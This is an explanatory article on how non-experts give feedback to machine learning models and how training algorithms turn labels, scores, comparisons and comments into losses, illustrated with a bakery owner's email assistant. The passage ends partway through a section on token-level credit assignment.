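# Feedback that is easy for people to give and feedback that models can learn from

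## What feedback is and how it changes a model

In machine learning, human feedback is information people give about what a model did or should do. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules a programmer wrote. A language model, the kind behind chatbots and email assistants, produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers use feedback to correct a model's mistakes and adapt it to what people want. Much of that feedback comes from non-experts, people without training in machine learning, who may well be specialists in another field such as medicine or design.

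Non-experts can usually explain in plain words what they dislike about an output. But the procedures that change models have mostly used categories, numbers, and choices between two outputs instead.

### One comment in six formats

A bakery owner uses an email assistant built on a language model. When a customer who has bought bread from her every week for eleven years orders two loaves, the assistant drafts this reply: "Dear Mrs Carter, We acknowledge receipt of your order and will advise you of the collection time." The owner types, "Don't be so stiff with people we've known for years." This is free-text feedback, a comment in ordinary language, and one of several formats she could have used to express her judgement.

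| Format | What the owner supplies |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | One click that marks the draft as bad |
| Score | 2 out of 5 |
| Comparison | Of two drafts, she prefers the one that opens "Hi Ruth" to the one that opens "Dear Mrs Carter" |
| Rewritten email | "Hi Ruth, two sourdoughs for Saturday, no problem. See you then!" |
| General rule | "If a customer has ordered from us for more than two years, use their first name and leave out formal phrases." |
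| Direct change to the model | She turns down a formality setting inside the model, or alters the numbers that produce formal wording |

Each format loses or adds something. The thumbs-down omits her reason, which could equally have been the length. The score adds how bad the draft was. Two drafts usually differ in several ways, so her choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. The rewritten email shows the tone she wants but not which other customers should get it. The general rule does specify which customers, but only because she has now decided that "years" means two, which her comment left open. To make the direct change, she would first have to find the right setting, and turning it down everywhere would make her letters to the tax office chatty too. The scope of a piece of feedback is the set of situations it covers, and most of these formats leave it unstated.

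The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) sorts feedback into evaluative, corrective, guidance and implicit kinds. The thumbs-down, score and comparison are evaluative, the rewritten email is corrective, and the rule is guidance. If the owner silently deleted the draft and wrote her own, that would be implicit feedback. The survey also separates feedback on a whole output from feedback on part of it. If she highlighted "We acknowledge receipt" before clicking thumbs-down, the click would give much more information.

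### Parameters, training and fine-tuning

What the assistant writes depends on its parameters, also called weights. In a report on AI models with downloadable weights, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes them as numbers that help determine a model's output in response to an input. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets their values. The developer supplies data, such as customers' messages paired with good replies, and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the data. Suppose a reply begins "Hi Ruth". The loss is high while the model gives "Hi" a small chance of coming first, and it falls as that chance rises.

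The training algorithm works out in which direction a small change to each parameter would lower the loss. It moves all the parameters a little way in that direction, then repeats the calculation with more data. In symbols, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $t$ counts the steps, $\nabla L$ (the gradient) holds the slope of the loss along each parameter, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

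Language models are typically trained in more than one stage. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of existing text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. It is one of several "post-training" techniques, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from these.

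Pretraining leaves problems that feedback can address. In the course slides *Human in the Loop*, the Stanford computer scientist Diyi Yang points out that an objective based on imitating human text does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. The objective also pushes the model to imitate bad writing, such as stiff business correspondence, along with good.

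None of this happens when the owner types her comment into the chat. Her comment becomes part of the model's input, which makes the next draft warmer but leaves the parameters unchanged. If she opens a new conversation without the comment, the stiffness is likely to return. A product can get round this by saving her comment and inserting it into later inputs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions such memory stores among the ways users can tailor a model, and describes fine-tuning as a more heavyweight intervention. A model update, in the strict sense, is a lasting change to the model made through its training data, its loss or its parameters, so a saved note is not one.

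*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) points to methods that use written feedback to improve a model's instructions without changing its weights. These methods sometimes outperform weight updates after far fewer rounds.

An update based on one user's feedback would also affect other users. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes extracting feedback from real chats, including one where a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. Training on that as a general correction would lead the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers therefore had a second model judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users asking the same question. The bakery owner's comment would probably fail that test, since another firm may want formal letters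 to its oldest clients.

### Three places where feedback can enter

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, give the standard account of how a judgement becomes an update. They picture two people: a practitioner who builds and maintains the model, and a doctor, lawyer or official who knows the subject but not the technology. Their setting is supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that pair an input $x$ with the wanted output $y$. Training then means solving

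$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$$

The formula finds the parameter setting in the permitted set $\Theta$ that gives the smallest total when the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is added up over every example in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. For the email assistant, $x$ would be a customer's message together with what the bakery knows about that customer, and $y$ would be the reply the owner wants. Feedback can change the data, the loss or the permitted parameters.

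Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a public official and a model that predicts whether a project proposal will get funding. The official asks that funding become more likely as population rises. The practitioner can act on the request in three ways.

She can change the data from $\mathcal{D}$ to $\mathcal{D}'$ by adding or removing examples. For instance, she might add pairs of proposals that differ only in the town's population, mark only the one from the larger town as funded, and retrain the model.

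She can add a penalty to the loss, so that $\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \mathcal{R}$. The penalty $\mathcal{R}$ grows whenever the predicted chance of funding drops as population rises, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty weighs relative to fitting the data.

Or she can shrink the set of permitted parameters from $\Theta$ to $\Theta'$ and search only among settings that satisfy the official's condition. If the model multiplies population by a single weight and adds the result to a score, she rules out negative weights.

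These routes differ in how strongly they enforce the rule. New examples only nudge the model, and it may still break the rule on proposals unlike any in the data. A penalty increases the loss when the model breaks the rule, but if $\lambda$ is low, the model can still break it where doing so improves the fit to the data. Restricting the parameters guarantees the result, provided the practitioner can tell which settings obey the rule. In a large neural network she usually can't, because no single weight represents population. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to find the right $\mathcal{D}'$, $\mathcal{L}'$ or $\Theta'$, and that different routes can sometimes lead to the same parameters.

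The official supplied one sentence, and the practitioner made every decision after that. The bakery owner has no practitioner to help her, so software has to make those decisions before her comment can update the model.

### Feedback on single cases and on the whole task

Chen and colleagues also separate two levels of feedback. Observation-level feedback concerns how the model should behave on a few specific cases. For example, a radiologist might mark the correct findings on individual X-rays. Domain-level feedback is a general statement about the task, such as the radiologist's description of which region of an X-ray matters. Chen and colleagues combine the two levels with the three kinds of update to get six combinations, and give examples from the methods they review.

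| | Change the data | Change the loss | Change the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | An expert states that everyone under 18 should get a negative label, and a small program (a labelling function) applies this to many unlabelled examples | An expert asks for fairness between groups, and the practitioner adds a penalty for unequal outcomes | An expert adjusts the weights of a simple, transparent model by hand |
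| Single cases | An expert labels the examples on which the model is least certain | An expert judges whether pairs of people deserve the same treatment, and the practitioner derives a penalty from the answers | An expert adds a new property to each example, which gives the model a further parameter to use |

Each level of feedback has its own drawback. Zelikman (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop*, a set of notes on Yang's lecture, calls feedback on single cases precise and easier to build into training, but notes that the rule behind it remains ambiguous. The email to Ruth alone could mean that regulars get first names, that Saturday orders do, or that all emails should be shorter. General statements are clear in meaning but harder to build into training. They also affect more cases. Yang contrasts a labelling function that covers more than 10,000 examples with a person who labels 100, and urges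 caution about large changes that nobody has thought through.

The owner's comment belongs to both levels, because a single draft provoked it but it refers to everyone the bakery has "known for years". Chen and colleagues leave the practitioner to sort comments by level, which they admit is an unnatural task. They imagine a lawyer reviewing a model that predicts reoffending. If the lawyer says that some factor usually matters little, the practitioner can generate data in which that factor has no connection with the outcome, or penalise the model for relying on it. But the lawyer may say only "I have a general sense of what the model should not do." The practitioner can't turn that into an update without asking further questions, for example by giving the lawyer a series of paired cases to judge.

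### The trade-off

Comments like the lawyer's are why Chen and colleagues consider open-ended feedback harder to use than a choice from fixed options. Yang's slide "Trade-offs: Human-friendly vs. Model friendly" lists nine forms of feedback, including labelling more examples, commenting in natural language and changing parameters directly. Yang rates updating the objective as more effective for the model and labelling as less effective, unless it is done on a large scale. For non-experts, Yang suggests that natural language feedback may be the most human-friendly, followed by labelling and then manipulating the model. The order may be reversed for experts, because they know more about which feedback is effective and reliable.

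The slide says "maybe" twice and cites no study for either ranking, so both are conjecture. The deck credits many of its slides to Sherry Wu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Zelikman's notes from April 2023 already state the non-expert ranking as what most people generally prefer, and give precision as the reason experts may reverse it. By December, *Designing, Evaluating, and Learning from Human-AI Interactions*, a conference tutorial by Wu, Yang and Santy, presented the non-expert ranking without any "maybe" and still without evidence. Yang's *Learning from Human Preferences*, from a later edition of the course, keeps the list of formats and the three kinds of update but drops the ranking. Only studies of people giving feedback can settle whether the ranking holds.

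In *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2021) survey 20 representative systems that learn from human feedback on language tasks. They find that a like or dislike is easy to collect but can oversimplify what the person meant, while ratings allow for cases in between. Both can be used in training almost as they are. For example, one translation system used a five-point rating directly as the reward that training is meant to increase. Natural language, in their view, represents people's intentions better but is "vague and hard for the machine to interpret". Their judgement that numbers carry less information comes from reading the literature, and they did not measure how much less. Their ideas for future work include a chatbot that lets users modify its parameters by typing, which is much the same as what the bakery owner is asking for. A user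 could, for instance, ask the chatbot to refer to them as "they".

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give the most exact statement of what feedback should be in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a paper on how to combine the wishes of many people. They want feedback to be natural to give, informative about the person's preferences and values, and usable by developers to align an AI system. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would be natural and usable but uninformative. Asking them to rank neural networks by inspecting the weights would give usable data, but the task is unnatural and the answers would reveal nothing about what people want. Comments in an open text box may well be natural and informative, but Conitzer and colleagues judged them unusable, "at least, with current methods".

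Conitzer and colleagues had already suggested getting around this by using a language model to convert free-form comments into formal preference data. They also suggested that people could choose their own format. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) explores a related idea, using reward models (models that score outputs in place of a person) for six types of feedback so that the type can suit the task or the user.

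By 2025 their conclusion about open text needed revising. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) reports training a model on written comments instead of scores. Comments in the casual, subjective style of ordinary users raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics tests from 27% to 32.8%. With precise comments in the style of a professional reviewer, accuracy was 2.5 points higher still, so the casual comments produced more than half of the gain that the precise ones did. However, a language model wrote both sets of comments, and real users are likely to be less consistent. Mathematics is also an easier case, because an answer is right or wrong regardless of who asked, whereas the right tone for an email depends on how long the sender has known the recipient.

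## What non-experts find easy to give

A feedback format can be easy because it takes little time per item, takes little mental effort, requires no knowledge of how the model works, or lets people say what they mean. A format that is easy in one way may be hard in another. A thumbs-down on the letter to Ruth takes the bakery owner a second but leaves out her reason. A comment includes the reason but takes longer. Rewriting the email takes longer still, although she may barely have to think about it because she has written hundreds like it. Moving a formality slider is quick but requires some knowledge of the model.

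Time per item can also mislead, because some formats need far more items than others. *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) points out that labels are easy to provide, but a user may have to provide a great many before the model is accurate enough.

### Time and mental effort

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) measured how hard people find four kinds of feedback. Half of the 144 online participants worked on landing a simulated spacecraft, and the other half worked on one-word captions for photographs. Everyone answered five questions for each kind of feedback and then ranked the four kinds.

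| Kind of feedback | Landing task | Caption task | Preference rank (landing, captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Land the craft with the keyboard | Type a caption | 1st, 3rd |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Judge a video of one landing | Judge one caption | 3rd, 1st |
| Comparison | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions | 2nd, 2nd |
| Marking the good part | Select the best stretch of a video with a slider | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify the caption | 4th, 4th |

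In both tasks, participants took longest to mark the good part, and they rated it the most demanding and most frustrating kind of feedback to give. In the landing task, comparisons took longer than demonstrations or thumbs and felt harder than thumbs, which is unsurprising because participants had to watch two videos. In both tasks, people were also less confident in their comparisons than in their thumbs. Participants in the landing task still preferred comparisons to thumbs, so people don't simply choose whatever takes the least effort.

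Koppol and colleagues also had participants press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. People usually react more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention. But in the caption task, participants reacted fastest while marking photographs, the format they rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that because marking was slower, it may have given people more opportunities to respond. The evidence that marking is hard therefore comes from the time it took and participants' own ratings, not from their reaction times.

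The number of possible answers was a poor guide to how hard a feedback format was to use. A pilot who can press one of four keys at each of $T$ moments has $4^T$ possible flights to choose from, which is over a million for only ten moments, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating or a comparison has two possible answers. Participants still found demonstrations among the easiest formats to use, although Koppol and colleagues had expected effort to grow with the number of possible answers. This is probably because people steer without considering every possible flight, and caption a picture without running through every word they know.

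The same may be true of comments, since there are countless ways to phrase one, but the study did not include free-text feedback. The closest equivalent was typing a one-word caption. Participants were more confident in these captions than in any other answers they gave in that task, even though typing came third in their preferences.

Giving labels can become tiresome after an hour, even if each one is easy. Active learning is a common way to reduce the number of labels a model needs. The program picks the examples whose labels would help it most and asks a person about those. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a review of studies of people who train models interactively, describes what happened when people taught a robot this way. The robot learned faster, but its constant questions annoyed its teachers, some of whom said they would "turn their brain off" or "lose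 track of what they were teaching". The robot learned just as fast when it asked only some of the time, and people liked that better. They were happiest when they could decide when the robot was allowed to ask.

### What people say when they can say anything

People also object to giving labels because labels let them express so little. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys research on how people correct models that process language. It mentions an experiment in which some participants called their own feedback inadequate when they could only confirm or correct the model's label.

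Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) removed that restriction in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*. Thirteen students without a computer science background worked one at a time with pens and printed emails from the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the American energy company. Software had sorted the emails into four folders, including Personal and Enron News, and each printout came with an explanation of the software's choice. The students had 45 minutes to correct mistakes and suggest improvements in any way they liked.

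One of the two sorting programs gave every word $j$ a weight $w_{jk}$ for every folder $k$. It then put an email in the folder with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(k) = \sum_j w_{jk}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the word appears in the email and 0 if it doesn't. Words are this program's features, meaning the properties of an example that a model uses.

The students made 331 suggestions. Of these, 53% named features, mostly words, that the software should start or stop using. Another 12% concerned weights and were often vague, such as the suggestion that "payroll" should come before "year". Some of the others did not fit the formula. One student wanted typing errors to count as a sign that an email was personal, and replies to go in the same folder as the messages they answered. Another thought a message belonged in Enron News because the company's chairman had sent it.

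Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the algorithms they used could have incorporated about half of these suggestions. About 27% would have been fairly straightforward to incorporate, and another 24% would also have required common-sense knowledge, such as which words are typical of business talk. Language models now have much of that knowledge, so a similar study today would probably find far more of the suggestions usable.

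The students' suggestions depended partly on what they saw. For example, 69% of the suggestions about weights came in response to explanations that listed keywords. The students were also sorting a stranger's email. On 22% of the emails, both they and the software disagreed with the employee who had originally filed them. The employee may have misfiled some, but probably also knew things about the senders that nobody else did. The bakery owner has the same kind of knowledge, because she knows who Ruth is.

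People explain their preferences in similarly varied ways. In *Beyond Feature Relevance* (Gajos, 2009), a two-page report on a preliminary study, participants chose between pairs of digital cameras and explained each choice in their own words. Some named a single feature ("I hate AA batteries"). Others set a price limit or described a trade-off, and one would have chosen the Pentax if it had cost the same as the other camera. Gajos added these explanations to the training data. Price limits, general preferences, combinations of features and hypothetical cases like the Pentax each improved the model's predictions modestly, but more than the names of relevant features did. The report doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the gains.

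Even a very short comment can be useful. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment with MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which users could respond to a suggestion with "Like this, but less violent". The software then looked for similar films that were less violent. Of the participants, 89% liked the feature and 79% wanted the site to keep it. The owner's comment has the same form (like this, but less stiff), except that she wants the change only for certain customers.

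### Reward buttons that people use for instructions

When an interface gives people no way to say something, they may use another control to say it. *Teachable robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) studied this in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a high reward. Researchers had often let a person supply the reward, assuming it would work like a reward that a programmer defines in advance. Thomaz and Breazeal tested that assumption by having people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake.

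As Amershi and colleagues describe the experiment, people gave rewards by dragging the mouse. The direction of the drag made the reward positive or negative, and the length of the drag set the reward's size. People could also attach a reward to a particular object. The instructions said people could not tell the robot which action to take, but they found a way to do so. For instance, they rewarded an empty bowl the robot had not yet touched, because they wanted the robot to pick it up.

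When people use a reward to guide what a robot does next, a standard algorithm treats it as feedback on what the robot has just done, so it reinforces the previous action, which may have been useless. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and the algorithm so that people could give guidance about future actions, and the robot learned significantly better.

People also gave more positive rewards than negative ones. Later researchers confirmed this with a simulated frog that people taught to find its way to water, and showed that this bias can make a learning program avoid its goal. Many learning programs try to maximise their total reward over the long run. Reaching the water ends the task, and so ends the praise. If people give more praise than criticism along the way, the frog therefore collects more reward by wandering about than by reaching the water.

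The bakery owner's feedback could easily cause the same problem in training. If the assistant's next draft is warmer than the last but still too formal, she might click thumbs-up to mean "keep going", and training would treat the click as approval of the remaining formality.

Another experiment in Amershi and colleagues' review suggests that people don't think of rewards as a complete way to teach. Participants trained a simulated drone without knowing that a person was controlling its responses. They could demonstrate a mission, give an example of a concept, or give feedback on what the drone had done. No participant taught by feedback alone, and they generally gave feedback after using one of the other methods.

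### What people leave out, and why numbers are hard

Even when people can write whatever they like, they leave things out. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe such feedback as incomplete and imprecise. They cite research by Ghai and colleagues (2021) in which people usually commented on the few features that differed most from what they expected and ignored the others. The owner did the same when she commented only on the draft's stiffness. Her rewritten email also tells Ruth that the bread is for Saturday, which the assistant's draft didn't mention. A system that learned from her comment alone could write a friendly email that still left out the day.

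In 2009, Stumpf and colleagues measured how much this selectiveness matters by using the students' earlier comments about words and weights to train the classifier that scored emails by their words. One method turned the comments into constraints. The classifier had to ignore any word a student had rejected, while a word a student had promoted had to count in favour of the folder and outrank the ten most informative words the student had not chosen. On average, this classifier was less accurate than one trained only on the students' corrected folders, by about 5% when the students had commented on keyword explanations and about 3% when they had commented on explanations that showed a similar email.

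One reason was that the students tended to name obvious words. Suggesting "enron" for the Enron News folder added nothing, because the classifier had already learned it. Some students also named too few words to affect the total scores much. Some constraints forced the classifier into worse settings than it would otherwise have found.

The same comments worked better in a method that used them to build a second, simpler classifier, which counted how many of a student's chosen words for each folder appeared in an email. The two classifiers together sorted a large set of unfiled emails, and their most confident results became new training examples. With comments on keyword explanations, accuracy was higher than with training on corrected folders alone for 11 of the 13 students. With comments on similar emails, it was higher for 7 of 12, which could be due to chance. The test was small, with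 feedback on only 11 emails from two folders, but it shows that selective comments can help a model if the training method doesn't treat them as strict rules.

The timing of the comments also matters. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) applied people's keyword feedback to a classifier in real time, while it still had little data. Its accuracy improved, but its behaviour often fluctuated widely at first.

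Non-experts also find it hard to give feedback as numbers. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, citing research by Ghai and colleagues, report that people, "especially lay people", are not good at adjusting weights. They connect this with a broader finding that everyday explanations usually describe causes and rarely mention probabilities. The bakery owner can say that "Dear Mrs Carter" makes the email stiff, but she would have no idea whether the weight on "Dear" should be 0.3 or 0.7.

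Ratings cause similar trouble. According to Gajos, people's numerical ratings are inconsistent and unreliable unless the scale is well grounded, and asking which of two options they prefer works much better. Participants in Koppol and colleagues' study were less confident in comparisons than in giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This doesn't contradict Gajos, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't use a numerical scale, and people can make the same choice every time even if they are unsure of it.

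A scale is well grounded when its units already mean something to the person using it. One participant in the camera study would have given up AA batteries to save 250 dollars, and shoppers know what 250 dollars is worth. For the same reason, the owner could probably decide how many years make someone an old customer.

### Do experts and non-experts prefer opposite formats?

To test Yang's conjectured ranking directly (comments, then labels, then changing the model by hand, with the order reversed for experts), researchers would need to have both experts and non-experts use all three formats on the same task. None of the studies described here did that, leaving aside a University of Florida study of four input methods, which belongs with the experiments on model improvement. The students in the email experiment all lacked a computer science background. Koppol and colleagues asked participants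 for their age and gender but don't report their experience with machine learning.

The evidence partly supports the ranking for non-experts. People gave comments willingly and in large numbers, and comments give them the most room to say what they mean. But if "easy" means quick and undemanding, there is also a strong case for thumbs. Participants in the caption task chose thumbs first, although comments were not among the options.

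Whether changing the model by hand is the hardest kind of feedback to give depends on the control. Non-experts find weights hard to set, but Amershi and colleagues also describe ManiMatrix, which shows how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake and lets people click to make one kind less common. Novices in machine learning used it quickly and effectively. They had to know which mistakes mattered most to them, such as losing a real email to the spam folder, but did not need to understand the model's parameters.

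There is less evidence about experts. Amershi and colleagues describe one study in which participants, ranging from novices to experts, used a tool to combine several classifiers by hand. In a one-hour session, they built combinations as good as the best published ones, but the review doesn't compare the novices with the experts. The remark that "especially lay people" adjust weights badly suggests that experts do it better, but not that they find it easier than writing a comment.

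Yang reverses the order because experts know better which feedback works. That knowledge could help them predict what a change to the model will do, but they could still write a comment just as quickly. A machine learning engineer who ran the bakery might still type "Don't be so stiff", particularly if she only wanted the next email to sound right.

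## What a training algorithm needs from feedback

People understand "Don't be so stiff", but a training algorithm can't use the sentence directly. Feedback can change a model only after a person or program turns it into a loss. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, calls feedback "optimizable" if it can be turned into a loss. Labels, scores and comparisons each have a standard loss, so a computer can calculate how to change every parameter.

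### A loss for a label

Suppose the email assistant's developer wants a small second model that flags stiff drafts. For each draft, this model computes a number $s$ and converts it into a probability $p$ that the draft is stiff. The conversion uses the logistic function $\sigma$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The owner's label $c$ is 1 for "stiff" and 0 for "fine". The usual loss for labels is cross-entropy:

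$$L = -\big[c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\big]$$

She labels the letter to Ruth as stiff, which leaves only $-\log p$. If the model had given "stiff" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 (with natural logarithms). At 0.8 it would have been 0.22. The slope of the loss along any one parameter $\theta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = (p - c)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The first factor is the model's error, here $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. The second is the effect of that parameter on $s$, which software can calculate for all the parameters together. One click is therefore enough to calculate a small change to every parameter.

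Labels can also train the assistant itself. *Bridging the Gap* describes systems that keep only the outputs people marked as good and train on them with the loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the whole output. This trains the assistant to imitate its own drafts that got a thumbs-up and discards those that got a thumbs-down.

### A loss for a score

The owner's 2 out of 5 is harder to use. It came out of her head, so no formula connects it to the parameters, and it doesn't supply a better email to imitate. Policy-gradient methods get round this by working with the probability the model gave to the draft, which does depend on the parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, builds up to an update that looks like this for a whole draft:

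$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes draft $y$ in reply to message $x$, $R$ is the score, and $b$ is a baseline, the score that counts as average. The gradient points towards parameters that would make the draft more likely. Training moves the parameters in that direction if the score is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below. The corresponding loss is $-(R-b)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the loss for imitating a good draft multiplied by a weight, $R-b$, that can be negative.

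One common baseline is the average score of the other drafts for the same message. If three replies to Ruth score 2, 4 and 3, the first is 1.5 below its baseline, the second is 1.5 above, and the third matches. Training makes the first less likely and the second more likely, and leaves the third alone. If the other two drafts had each scored 1, the draft that scored 2 would have become more likely.

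### A loss for a comparison

For comparisons, most systems rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of people choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If $y_w$ is the draft the owner chose and $y_l$ the one she rejected, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

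A reward model learns to estimate these rewards by minimising $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$. Suppose it gives the "Hi Ruth" draft 1.2 and the "Dear Mrs Carter" draft 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the owner will choose "Hi Ruth" is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. She chooses it, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. Training still widens the gap a little, because 0.69 is less than 1. If she had chosen the formal draft, which had a probability of 0.31, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have narrowed the gap with a gradient more than twice as large.

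Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. A comparison therefore shows only which draft was better, not whether either was good.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model next scores new drafts, and the developer trains the assistant on those scores with policy-gradient steps. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data.

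Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They showed that if an assistant were already optimal for some reward under that penalty, anyone could recover the reward from its probabilities. The reward is $m(y)$ plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given message, with

$$m(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

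Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, which leaves a loss that contains only the assistant's own probabilities:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(m(y_w) - m(y_l)\big)$$

Training lowers the loss by making the chosen draft more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were at the start. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and producing dialogue.

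### What a sentence leaves open

None of these formulas has a place for the comment "Don't be so stiff with people we've known for years." First, the comment doesn't supply a target. It names a fault, but $y$ in the loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ has to be an actual reply. If a developer used the comment itself as $y$, the assistant would learn to answer Ruth's order by telling her not to be so stiff.

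The comment also has no magnitude. "So stiff" could mean 1 out of 5 or 3 out of 5, and the size of the update depends on which. Converting comments to numbers loses the differences between them. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* gives the example of a redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typing errors. Both might get 0.8. Any number assigned to a remark like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" would be arbitrary.

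A training algorithm also needs the scope of a comment, meaning the requests it applies to. "People we've known for years" covers Ruth's order and probably the flour supplier, but it's unclear whether it covers a reminder to an old customer about an unpaid bill. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied comments such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" and found that models tended to apply them far too widely. With existing methods, the better a model followed a comment where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed where it didn't. The paper's own method had a language model write requests that the comment did and didn't cover before training.

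Finally, nothing links the comment to the words it criticizes. A person can see that "We acknowledge receipt" is stiff and "order" isn't, but the loss has no term for this difference.

A thumbs-down has no stated scope either, and it doesn't point to particular words. Training can still use it because the formulas assume that the click applies to this draft for this message, that it counts as one unit of disapproval, and that every word is partly at fault. The owner's sentence contains more information about scope and fault than the click does, but there is no formula that can use that information.

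### How much a simple answer can carry

The answer to a question with $N$ possible answers carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most 1 bit, a score out of five at most about 2.3, and a full ranking of four drafts, which has $4! = 24$ possible orders, at most about 4.6. The amount is lower when people can guess the answer in advance. If nine drafts in ten get a thumbs-up, each click carries about 0.47 bits on average.

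Longer answers take more time to give, so bits per answer can overstate their efficiency. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed online participants who judged whether words were positive or negative. They estimated that one label took 4.4 seconds, while ranking four words and marking where the positive ones ended took 17.3 seconds. They then simulated raters and found that a classifier needed fewer than 200 rankings to reach 75% accuracy, compared with about 1,300 labels. At the estimated speeds, the rankings would take just under an hour and the labels a little over an hour and a half, so ranking's advantage is much smaller in time than in number of answers.

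Text can supply far more information than a score. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a model learning from example text gets more information from longer text, whereas a policy-gradient method gets roughly the same amount from each output, whatever its length. For outputs thousands of words long, the score supplies about a thousand times less information per word. By this estimate, the owner's rewritten email gives the assistant much more information than her 2 out of 5. But some of the extra information concerns things she may not care about, such as the exclamation mark at the end.

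All these figures are upper limits, and a rater who misses the point can leave a label with almost no useful information in it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a comparison between two outputs with the equation

$$\log \frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality a careful rater would find, $\beta$ is how much attention the rater pays to it (a different $\beta$ from the penalty strength above), and $\eta$ is any habit that affects the choice, such as picking the first answer. Suppose two drafts are equally warm but one gives Ruth the wrong collection day. Raters who don't check the order will split about evenly, and a standard reward model will conclude that the drafts are equally good. In Xing's terms, the comparison is hard because the difference is hidden, but the data look the same as if the difference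 were small.

Collecting more labels helps only slowly. To find out which draft is better, a developer needs on the order of $1/(\beta^2\Delta^2)$ comparisons, so halving the raters' attention quadruples the number. If raters ignore the relevant difference, no number of comparisons is enough. Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and found inconsistencies that were too large to be due to chance and that no single set of rewards could reproduce. This fits the theory, although disagreements in taste between voters could produce similar patterns.

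### Finding the words that earned the score

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole draft is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n$$

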